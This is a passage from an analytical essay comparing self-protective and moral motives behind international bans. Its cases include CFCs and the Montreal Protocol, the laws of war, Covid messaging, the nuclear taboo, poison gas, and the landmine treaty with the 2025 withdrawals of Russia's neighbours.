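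Most governments met their deadlines. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its last CFC plants several years later with foreign money. Smugglers also sold thousands of tonnes of CFCs in the United States and Europe. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no CFC production. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

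The reports were not complete. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11, which companies had used mainly to make foam, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than in the preceding decade. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked the gas, but they couldn't account for the increase, which meant someone was making it again. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China and worldwide had fallen back to about their earlier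 levels.

The known offenders were private companies, whose incentives differed from China's. A foam maker kept all the savings from using a cheaper chemical, while its own emissions added almost nothing to its owner's risk of skin cancer. A state's motive to protect itself doesn't automatically pass to its citizens, so the government has to find violators who don't share that motive and enforce the ban against them. Scientists took about six years to notice and publish the increase, and they could locate much of it only because monitoring stations were downwind of eastern China. No one has located all the remaining sources.

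### Did shared danger or cheap substitutes do the work?

The expected damage to the ozone layer gave governments a reason to replace CFCs, and by the American estimates it would have justified a far higher price. A sceptic could say that governments gave up CFCs because they lost little by it, kept the bomb because they would have lost much more by giving it up, and would have done the same whatever anyone said about a danger to humanity. But a substitute that costs more than the original gives nobody a reason to switch. Regulation also helped to produce the substitutes that made the treaty cheap. In 1987 good substitutes were available for spray cans but were still largely a prospect for refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had scaled back its search for alternatives around 1980, and in 1986 it said that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market.

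Danger alone was not enough either. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but their government had a large CFC exporter to consider and was slow to accept deep cuts. China and India had access to the same research as everyone else but joined only when other countries offered to pay. Their people also faced less risk of skin cancer than the fair-skinned populations of Europe and North America. These governments were all responding to the same treaty, so the differences among them are better evidence than a comparison of ozone with the bomb. Those differences suggest that the danger gave governments a reason to act, while cost determined how soon they acted and how much help they wanted.

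The test ban doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because underground testing both provided a substitute for atmospheric testing and removed most of the fallout that people feared.

The contrast between the bomb and CFCs may have more to do with who the victims were. The dead of Hiroshima were citizens of an enemy country, but Americans could imagine strontium-90 in their own children's bones and skin cancer in their own families. Visible harm doesn't explain the contrast, because the Baruch Plan failed after the world had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and states agreed to restrict CFCs when nobody could point to a person the ozone hole had killed.

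Agreement on the facts helped to strengthen the ozone treaty, but it could not have done as much for the Baruch Plan. Aircraft could measure what chlorine did to ozone. Everyone already knew what atomic bombs did to cities, but Truman and Stalin had no way to measure whether their countries would be safer with the bombs.

Military value made the greatest difference because it determined what would happen to a country that gave up a technology while others kept it. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they signed the Montreal Protocol, but neither could use CFCs to threaten the other. A country that gave up CFCs while others cheated would receive somewhat more ultraviolet light and lose some business, whereas one that gave up atomic bombs while an enemy secretly kept them could lose its independence.

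## Do self-protective bans get stronger compliance than moral ones?

The cases so far are mixed. Fear of ultraviolet light helped to end the production of CFCs, but fear of its own germs didn't stop the Soviet Union from making anthrax. Moral opposition to the slave trade kept British warships patrolling the African coast for decades. These few cases differ in almost every respect, so they can't show which motive usually leads to better compliance.

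A direct test would take a large sample of bans, use archives to work out why each government joined, and compare how well the governments complied. The main statistical studies of treaties sort them by subject, design or the countries involved, and leave out motive. For example, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for a very broad review, provides for comparisons by policy area, type of enforcement, outcome measured, number of countries and research method. The results of these studies still give indirect evidence about motive, because human rights treaties depend more on conscience than arms treaties do.

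### Which treaties achieve their purpose?

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise that review, which they and their colleagues published in 2022. The researchers found 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. One study might measure child labour and another imports, so they put the findings on one scale by converting each into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. But a small effect can get a high score if there is plenty of data, so the scores are a better guide to how clearly a treaty worked than to how much good it did.

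The researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. They linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

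One would expect a moral ban to fare that way among governments that don't share the morality. But security and environmental treaties didn't stand out from human rights treaties, as they should have if fear secured better results. The comparison is crude, because a category such as "environment" covers both the Montreal Protocol and treaties to protect animals that no country needs for its own safety. Researchers have also studied many treaties too little to detect a benefit. An effect is also different from compliance, because a government that promises only to go on doing what it already does will comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect.

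The success of trade treaties is better evidence that countries comply out of self-interest than that they comply out of fear. Each country gains from its partners' lower tariffs and can raise its own again if they cheat. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, these treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. In the other policy areas, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

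This fits the earlier calculation, in which only a penalty deters a state that isn't harmed by its own cheating. It doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a weak treaty work, because governments that already intend to comply have less reason to refuse penalties. It also doesn't show that transparency is useless when each side would comply if it could trust the others to. Few human rights treaties address that situation, since governments don't torture their prisoners for fear that their neighbours will torture theirs.

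Some scholars of environmental treaties come closer to classifying them by motive. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a distinction between benign problems, on which governments want the same thing, and malign ones, on which their interests conflict. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community and think this explains why its members met their targets quickly. Chloride pollution in rivers is more malign, because countries upstream and downstream want different things. The distinction is plausible, but it can become circular. The European Community resisted deep cuts in CFCs until shortly before it accepted them, so an observer in 1985 might have called ozone a malign problem.

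The World Health Organization's code on recruiting foreign health workers is closer to a purely moral rule. It asks rich countries not to drain doctors and nurses from poor countries that are short of them. Four years after governments adopted it, researchers questioned officials and other informed people in four rich countries, and most reported no significant policy change as a direct result. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* partly explains this with an earlier theory that agreements with social aims need incentives that match the participants' self-interest. Under that theory, they also need institutions that promote compliance or penalise violations, and well-funded groups that press for action. The code is voluntary, so it could have failed as easily for lack of penalties as for lack of a selfish motive.

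### Compliance in wartime

Morrow (2007) studied compliance directly in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, which he later expanded into the book *Order within Anarchy*. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* explains how Morrow built his dataset, which covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and rated how well each state followed the rules towards the other on nine issues.

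Compliance varied greatly by issue. In a draft introduction to the book (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009), Morrow writes that states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, had a mixed record on prisoners of war, and generally broke the limits on attacking civilians. He finds that average compliance was lower on issues where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. For example, a few commanders decide whether an army uses gas, but any soldier at the front can shoot a man who is trying to surrender.

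One of Morrow's examples shows that the people who hold a government's prisoners may care little about its interests. On 15 August 1945, after hearing Emperor Hirohito announce Japan's surrender, a group of Japanese officers beheaded seventeen captured American airmen outside Fukuoka. Their government was about to be at the mercy of the Americans and could only lose by such killings. The government bore some of the blame, because a 1942 law had made air raids on Japan punishable by death.

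Morrow's other main explanation is reciprocity. When both enemies had ratified a treaty, each was more likely to show restraint and to answer a violation in kind. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply than those that had not, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. Morrow thinks treaties work by telling each side what to expect from the other. Chilton points out that, on this view, forcing a reluctant country to ratify is a mistake, because other countries then can't infer its intentions from its signature. Brazil's early promises to Britain about the slave trade were of this kind.

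A state that spares prisoners to protect its own captured soldiers is acting selfishly, but retaliation counts as a penalty in the earlier sum, not as part of *h*, the harm that a state does to itself. The threat of retaliation deters only while the enemy can strike back. Reciprocity does little for the clearest moral bans, because their victims usually can't retaliate. It also does little for bans on activities that endanger everyone, since no country would answer illegal CFC production by releasing CFCs of its own. Chilton likewise doubts that Morrow's theory can explain treaties on human rights or the climate. The laws of war therefore lie somewhere between self-protective and moral bans, and their record is a poor guide to how well states comply with either kind.

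During the Second World War, about 4 percent of Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million men. Morrow points out that Germany and the Western powers had both ratified the relevant treaties, while the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned the war in the east as one of conquest and extermination. The higher Soviet death rate could reflect a lack of reciprocity, a lack of conscience towards Soviet prisoners, or both.

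### Why good compliance can mean little

In the 1990s, several international law scholars argued that states keep most of their agreements with hardly any enforcement, and that most violations result from vague rules or weak administration. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant, because governments choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

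Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsing is useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

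A simple model of tariffs shows why the depth of an agreement matters. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each benefits from the other's cut but would do better by cheating, and as the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Only the threat that the other country will raise its tariffs again holds the deal together. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, a 5 percent cut requires the threat of only two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Other assumptions would change these figures, but deeper agreements would still need stronger punishments.

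It is hard to learn anything about motive from compliance rates, because some bans require their members to give up more than others. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never wanted germ weapons, so they comply without effort. Britain gave up a profitable business when it banned the slave trade. If a researcher classified the convention as self-protective and the slave trade ban as moral, the self-protective ban might appear to have better compliance only because most of its members had less to give up.

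Correcting for depth would also remove some of the effect the researcher was trying to measure, because it adjusts for small temptations to cheat, and a state has less to gain from cheating when it expects to harm itself by doing so. The model also assumes that each country would always like to cheat. In a trust game, a treaty can change states' behaviour a great deal without tempting them to break it, because each would have pursued the banned activity only for fear of the others.

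The same doubt applies to Poirier and Hoffman's finding that studies measuring a treaty's impact from the moment of signing found larger effects than studies measuring it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the legal obligations that follow. But governments may also tend to sign when they have already decided to change course.

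### One ranking, three explanations

Morrow's ranking is confounded, meaning that several possible causes vary together and the data can't separate them. Bans differ in the motives behind them, but also in how useful the forbidden activity is and how easily a government can detect and stop it. Under each of the three explanations in the table, we would expect roughly the same order.

| Rule protecting against | Record | Self-protection | Military usefulness | Control |
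|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Generally followed | Gas can blow back on the army that releases it | Masks and protective clothing reduce the advantage | A few commanders decide |
| Abuse of prisoners | Mixed | The abuse does not endanger the captor directly, but the enemy may hold its soldiers | Abuse saves food and guards, but makes enemies less willing to surrender | Many guards and front-line soldiers decide |
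| Attacks on civilians | Generally broken | The victims are mostly the enemy's people | Bombing or blockade may seem likely to shorten the war | Both commanders and ordinary soldiers decide |

Conscience explains this ranking less well. The scholars mentioned earlier expect norms against bodily harm to the innocent to have the widest appeal, yet the rules that protect civilians have the worst compliance record. Conscience may still have kept states from killing even more civilians, and disgust may have helped keep gas off the battlefield.

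Morrow's own explanation doesn't account for everything either. In June 1945 American bombers burned 22 percent of Fukuoka in a single night. Commanders planned the raid because they expected it to help win the war, so undisciplined soldiers weren't responsible for it. This suggests that usefulness mattered even when commanders had full control.

Morrow's data cover many pairs of enemies but only nine issues, and characteristics such as the usefulness of gas differ mainly between issues. Nine cases are far too few to separate the effect of motive from the effects of usefulness, control, detection and enforcement, and adding more wars wouldn't change that. A better design would compare governments that joined the same treaty for different reasons, since the forbidden activity would be the same for all of them. The researcher would still have to allow for differences in the governments' wealth,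 their rivals and what they would give up by complying.

### Fear and public spirit in the pandemic

Experiments can avoid confounding by randomly giving people different reasons for the same behavior. Covid suited such experiments because the same precaution often protects both the person who takes it and others. For *Don't get it or don't spread it* (2021), Jordan, Yoeli and Rand showed American adults in March 2020 a text and a flier that described the virus as a threat to them, to their community, or to both. The participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to wash their hands, stay at home and take other precautions.

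Across two studies, people who read about the threat to their community scored 82.5 on average, and those who read about the threat to themselves scored 79.9. This 2.6-point difference was small but statistically reliable. People who read the combined message averaged 81.1. Only one of the studies had a group that saw no message, and that group averaged 76.4.

The difference vanished within weeks. In the second half of April, Jordan and her colleagues asked 3,985 people about their intentions before and after they read a message. The personal message raised average intentions by 3.6 points and the community message by 3.3. Miyajima and Murakami repeated the experiment with 1,583 people in Japan that May and found the messages equally effective, as they report in *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention* (2021). In a further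 study, a message about protecting one's family did no better. Miyajima and Murakami suggest that once people were convinced that precautions were important, it may not have mattered much whom they were protecting.

Jordan and colleagues also found that people's intentions were more closely associated with how dangerous they thought the virus was to society than with how dangerous they thought it was to themselves. When the researchers considered both beliefs together in the first study, the standardised association was 0.47 for the threat to society and 0.07 for the personal threat. This is only a correlation. The messages had no significant effect on either belief, and people who were already careful may have been more inclined to call the virus a danger to society.

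None of these experiments tested a moral reason separately from fear of infection. Everyone who read that the virus threatened the community could also catch it, so the message added a public-spirited reason to a personal one. Most people seem to have had both reasons anyway. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey of North Americans and Europeans in which more than 80 percent said they kept their distance to protect both themselves and others.

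Intentions were also an unreliable sign of compliance. Miyajima and Murakami describe another Japanese experiment in which messages about protecting others raised some intentions but didn't lead people to report safer behaviour later. Jordan and colleagues tested behaviour in December 2020 by inviting 152,556 newsletter subscribers to sign up for a contact-tracing app. The combined message may have worked best, but the random assignment was imperfect. They also cite pre-pandemic field studies in which hospital staff responded better to hand-washing reminders that mentioned patients' safety than to ones that mentioned their own.

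### Do Americans reject nuclear weapons on principle?

A taboo should hold even when breaking it would be useful. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans have such a taboo against using nuclear weapons. They found only a weak aversion. Support for a nuclear strike rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target.

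The Americans who opposed a strike did so mainly because they feared it would set a precedent, and that another country might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Their restraint was therefore largely self-protective. Some may also have had moral objections and mentioned the precedent because it sounded more hard-headed, but those objections can't have been very strong among people who changed their minds when the weapon became more useful.

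Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, a secret American policy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while people in other countries would be more likely to doubt that it was just. Later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested whether people judge foreign governments more harshly than their own. Participants read about a possible nuclear attack, for example on a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory, and the researcher randomly varied which country would carry it out. Support was no lower when the attacker was an ally or partner than when it was the participants' own country, and support for attacks by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 percent.

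None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so participants had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation from them. About half still didn't support an attack. Some probably objected on principle, but others may have been undecided or worried about a wider war.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the earlier experiments for using invented situations without real political stakes. People may approve in a questionnaire of a nuclear strike that they would protest against in real life, or the reverse. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, the evidence that norms have only a limited influence on public attitudes is impressive but contested. The article also criticises researchers for dividing every explanation into calculation or morality, because this lumps together reasons that work in different ways. For example, fear of setting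 a precedent is a calculation, but it makes sense only if other governments pay attention to norms.

### Why governments may not behave like survey participants

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the surveys suggest that much of the public would have accepted it in some circumstances. Officials who considered using the weapons had to think about allies, nuclear-armed enemies, and what would happen next. Survey respondents bear none of the consequences and don't have to persuade generals and diplomats.

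The pandemic experiments also leave out the distrust that made atomic weapons so hard to control. A state that gives up a weapon has to consider whether a rival will exploit the decision, whereas a person can decide to wear a mask without that worry. The experiments involve small sacrifices too, such as washing one's hands more often, so they may reveal little about sacrifices as large as Britain's in suppressing the slave trade.

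Leaders may also apply different moral standards in office than in private. Someone who would risk her own life for a stranger may think it wrong to risk the lives of citizens who have trusted her to protect them. She could consistently be more generous than most people in her private life but more selfish than they would be when acting for her country. An experiment on private citizens can't detect this, because they aren't deciding on behalf of a country.

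Public attitudes can still influence a government that depends on votes, as the Dissenters showed in Britain. That might help explain why, in Morrow's data, ratification predicted compliance among democracies but not among other governments. But democracies also tend to have a free press and independent courts, which make violations harder to hide, so the difference needn't come from voters' consciences.

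## How have the two motives helped or hindered each other?

Most bans have had some supporters with moral motives and others with self-protective ones. British abolitionists presented their Act of 1806 as a prudent wartime measure. The parties to the 1961 drug convention called addiction both an evil and a danger. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention called germ warfare repugnant, after American officials had judged it nearly useless. In each case, there were moral and self-interested reasons for the same policy. The two motives can also conflict, as when a government objects to a weapon on principle but thinks it may need the weapon to survive.

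### Why armies held back from gas

Governments first banned poison gas at The Hague in 1899, when they promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No one had developed such a shell yet, and the delegates agreed largely because they didn't expect the promise to matter. In the First World War Germany released chlorine from cylinders and argued that this was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Even so, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the 1899 promise made later bans possible, because diplomats could present each one as repeating an old rule.

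After the First World War, chemical manufacturers and military gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep their budgets. Opponents of gas were spreading the same alarm, so hardly anyone disputed the claims, and the public demanded a ban instead of better preparations. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. But the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on using it first. That treaty never took effect, but it became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. According to *Taboo or not taboo* (Price, 2013), governments wanted the ban partly because they feared gas attacks on their own cities from the air. The moral stigma thus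 grew out of an exaggerated self-protective fear.

During the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them in battle. Conscience can't explain Germany's restraint, since the Nazis murdered millions with gas in their camps. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives practical reasons: many of Germany's newest agents were not in a form the army could deliver, raw materials were short, early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and the armed forces feared Allied retaliation.

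Winston Churchill had few scruples about using gas. In 1942 he publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. He later told his chief military assistant that it was absurd to consider morality, because attitudes to gas were "simply a question of fashion". The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* concludes from this that deterrence kept British and German gas in storage. But in July 1944, when Churchill's military advisers recommended against using gas, he complained that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He evidently thought moral opposition still had some influence, even though he didn't share it.

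Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation and lack of readiness both mattered, but they think moral and legal opposition helped produce both. Armies were unready partly because the ban had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon that officers trained with and planned around. Fear of retaliation also needs explaining, because the certainty of reprisals did not stop the same governments from burning each other's cities and sinking each other's merchant ships. Because gas was stigmatized, its first use would have been an unmistakable step that the enemy was bound to answer. If this is right, deterrence worked better because people already thought of gas as different.

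The war in the Pacific is a better test of conscience. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and Price and Tannenwald say that the United States had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. American forces still didn't use it, even in the last six weeks of the battle for Okinawa, when Germany had surrendered and could no longer take gas attacks in Asia as permission to use its own gas in Europe. President Franklin Roosevelt had said in 1943 that the opinion of civilised mankind outlawed gas, although the Senate had never ratified the Geneva Protocol. Roosevelt's successor went on to use atomic bombs, so American leaders were objecting to a kind of weapon, as people do when they follow a taboo, rather than to mass killing as such.

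Other governments did use gas against victims who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Both cases fit deterrence theory, but they also fit Price and Tannenwald's finding that the rule at first protected only countries that Europeans regarded as civilised. The 1899 declaration, for example, bound its parties only in wars with one another.

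### Syria and the value of a broken rule

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, killing some 1,400 people by the American government's count. President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that such an attack would cross a red line, and he prepared to bomb Syria. Russia then arranged for the Syrian government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them all up.

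Price argued that October that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which suggests that each thought it would lose standing by admitting it. Governments had largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, but many now condemned Syria's. Price also noted that 100,000 deaths from ordinary weapons had not led any country to intervene. Some critics found it perverse to care so much about 1,400 deaths from gas. He replied that a limit governments would defend was worth having, even if gas was not necessarily a worse way to die.

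The Syrian government only partly complied. It kept some undeclared weapons and attacked with chlorine, an industrial chemical it could legally possess. In April 2017 it used sarin again. The United States bombed Syrian targets that month, and did so again with Britain and France a year later. Carnegie Council's *The rise and fall and rise of chemical weapons* is more pessimistic than Price, saying that chemical attacks have "exploded onto the scene" after decades of relative disuse. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators thought the norm had survived, although the strikes threatened in 2013 never came and prosecutions looked unlikely.

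Scholars who say that a norm survives every violation risk making their claim impossible to refute. It would count against the taboo if governments openly defended using gas or if many more began to use it. Neither has happened, and Russia denies American and European accusations that it has used chemical agents in Ukraine. The stigma did not stop the Syrian government from using gas when it was fighting to survive, but it gave outsiders who were in no danger a reason to threaten that government. The threat, more than any change in the Syrian government's moral views, explains why Syria surrendered its declared stock.

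### Bans that left out the weapon's owners

By the mid-1990s, talks on limiting landmines had stalled because they required consensus and the governments that relied most on mines would not agree to much. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, whether or not the major powers came. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, and that it took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier arms treaty open to many countries. The signatories promised never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them.

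The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, an alliance of private groups, had changed what governments were arguing about. Officers usually discussed whether mines helped to defend a border. Campaigners talked about farmers and children who lost legs years after a war, and asked why any military benefit should excuse that. They could appeal to the existing rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a buried mine can't do. Price (2003) argues in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* that campaigners are more likely to succeed when they graft a new norm onto an accepted one. The campaigners also addressed security. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by a retired British brigadier, who found that mines had seldom made much difference in past wars. But the study was meant to answer the generals' objection, and the case for the ban rested on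 the victims.

By the tests set out at the start, the landmine ban was moral for Canada, whose own people were in no danger from mines, and largely self-protective for Cambodia and Mozambique, where mines were still maiming villagers. The United States, China and Russia never joined. At the final negotiations in 1997, the Americans asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, and the other delegations refused because they wanted no exceptions.

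Excluding these countries weakened the treaty less than one might expect. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States also largely behaved as if it had joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the United States made no new mines and used mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Stigma probably contributed to this restraint, but the United States also fought few wars in which it needed to defend a long front. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere.

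Opponents of nuclear weapons deliberately copied this campaign. For decades diplomats had discussed nuclear arms in terms of deterrence and stability, subjects on which the nuclear powers were the acknowledged experts. From 2010 the Red Cross, a group of governments including Norway, Austria and Mexico, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons asked instead what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Doctors, relief workers and survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at three conferences in 2013 and 2014. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear powers and almost all their allies had stayed away, so only the Netherlands voted against it.

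The humanitarian argument also appealed to self-interest. Speakers at the conferences cited research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, so even a country far from any war had a selfish reason to want the weapons gone. But the argument did not address whether nuclear powers would be safer without the bomb, which they considered the decisive question. The United States, Britain and France declared on the day of the vote that they would never join, saying that the treaty offered no solution to the threat from North Korea and disregarded the deterrence they relied on.

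No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Nearly all its members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so most gave up little by joining. Its supporters reply that they meant to stigmatise the weapons first and expected nuclear-armed states to join later, as some states with landmines joined the landmine treaty. That is hard to believe for the near future, given how Britain and France have acted. Both signed the landmine treaty and destroyed their mines, so they were open to humanitarian arguments about a weapon they could do without, but they have kept their nuclear weapons.

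### Why five neighbours of Russia went back to mines

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

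All five governments gave security as the reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that military threats to Russia's and Belarus's neighbours had significantly increased and that their own forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Lithuania's foreign minister called Vladimir Putin's Russia the greatest long-term "existential threat" to Europe (The Brussels Times, *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*). Finland said in its notice that it had to be ready for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025).

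None of these governments argued that mines were harmless. In his *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, the president acknowledged that Finland faced no immediate military threat, called mines defensive weapons, and promised to keep them in storage in peacetime. Finland then planned to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). It had finished destroying about the same number in 2015.

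Under the treaty, a country that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but the rule also gave a government that expected a war a reason to leave before it began. Ukraine, already at war, couldn't leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty didn't allow suspension. They expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, a response that New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered too weak.

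The five governments may never have had a strong moral conviction for fear to overcome. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025). Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. All five were late adopters, which Finnemore and Sikkink say often join for the sake of their standing, and the Baltic states were entering NATO and the European Union at the time. Norway, which hosted the final negotiations in 1997, stayed in the treaty even though it also borders Russia. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's.

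Estimates of the weapon's usefulness had changed too. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study of Finland's reversal by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, mentions politics in Finland and the United States and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to what the war in Ukraine had taught Finns about Russian strategy and tactics. Finland had given up mines when it thought it could manage without them. In the earlier sum, *g*, the gain from breaking the ban, had been small when Finland joined and had since become large, while the stigma had stayed much the same.

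### Can moral language weaken a protective ban?

A campaigner who calls an activity evil may win supporters who then won't accept a partial ban. The psychologist Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) showed more than 4,700 Americans messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, some giving moral reasons and others practical ones such as cost. Both kinds of message persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them less willing to compromise. The political scientist Timothy Ryan (2017) found that, on economic as well as social questions, people with moralised opinions opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them, and passed up material gains.

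Moral conviction can also make payments counterproductive. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) asked Iranians about deals in which their country would give up its nuclear programme. The minority who regarded the programme as a sacred value disapproved more strongly of a deal when it included economic benefits. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after other countries agreed to pay into a fund, and few people took offence at the payments. If governments had described making CFCs as a crime against humanity, voters in the paying countries might have seen the fund as a reward for criminals.

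These experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people, but professional diplomats negotiate treaties, and they are used to making concessions. Moral movements have also made large compromises. British abolitionists accepted £20 million in compensation for slaveholders, although many of them hated paying it. Price's review of research on campaigners found conflicting cases. One study credits Amnesty International's success to its refusal to trade principle for expediency, while another describes anti-corruption campaigners who did well by working with officials and appealing to self-interest. Price concludes that settling whether compromise helps campaigners would require a systematic comparison of successes and failures. In the landmine campaign, an exception for Korea might have brought in the United States, but other governments would then have asked for their own exceptions.

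Moral language can also make a common danger look like the opinion of one culture. Supporters of the ban on gas called it a standard of civilised conduct, and Italy used this language to argue that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics of his country's gas attacks that they lived "on a civilized continent" and that views differed. Several Arab governments later objected to the Chemical Weapons Convention because it would deprive them of gas while Israel kept nuclear weapons. A government that regards a ban as foreign moralising may also dismiss the warning behind it, even though a germ or a poisonous cloud is just as dangerous to people who reject the moral argument.

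Price and Tannenwald draw a more hopeful conclusion from the Arab objection, which is that a charge of hypocrisy ended up extending the norm. The governments that made the charge accepted that weapons of mass destruction were illegitimate and didn't defend the use of gas. They demanded that the category include other countries' weapons.

The main argument for moral language is that stigma reduces the need for policing, since nobody has to watch officials who never consider breaking a rule. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate, yet its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. A counterexample is the Soviet Union, which ran a germ weapons programme despite having signed a treaty that called such weapons repugnant. Stigma seems to work more by supplying people to do inspections than by replacing inspections. The campaign against landmines still publishes an annual report, *Landmine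 Monitor*, which counts casualties and names the governments that use mines.

### When the motives reinforced each other

Fear and moral objections reinforced each other when governments feared the banned weapon itself. In 1925 governments feared gas, so greater fear made them more eager for the ban that moral campaigners also wanted. Finland feared Russia, and mines seemed to offer protection, so greater fear made a ban on mines less attractive. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern only partly, because governments fear them in an enemy's hands but value their own.

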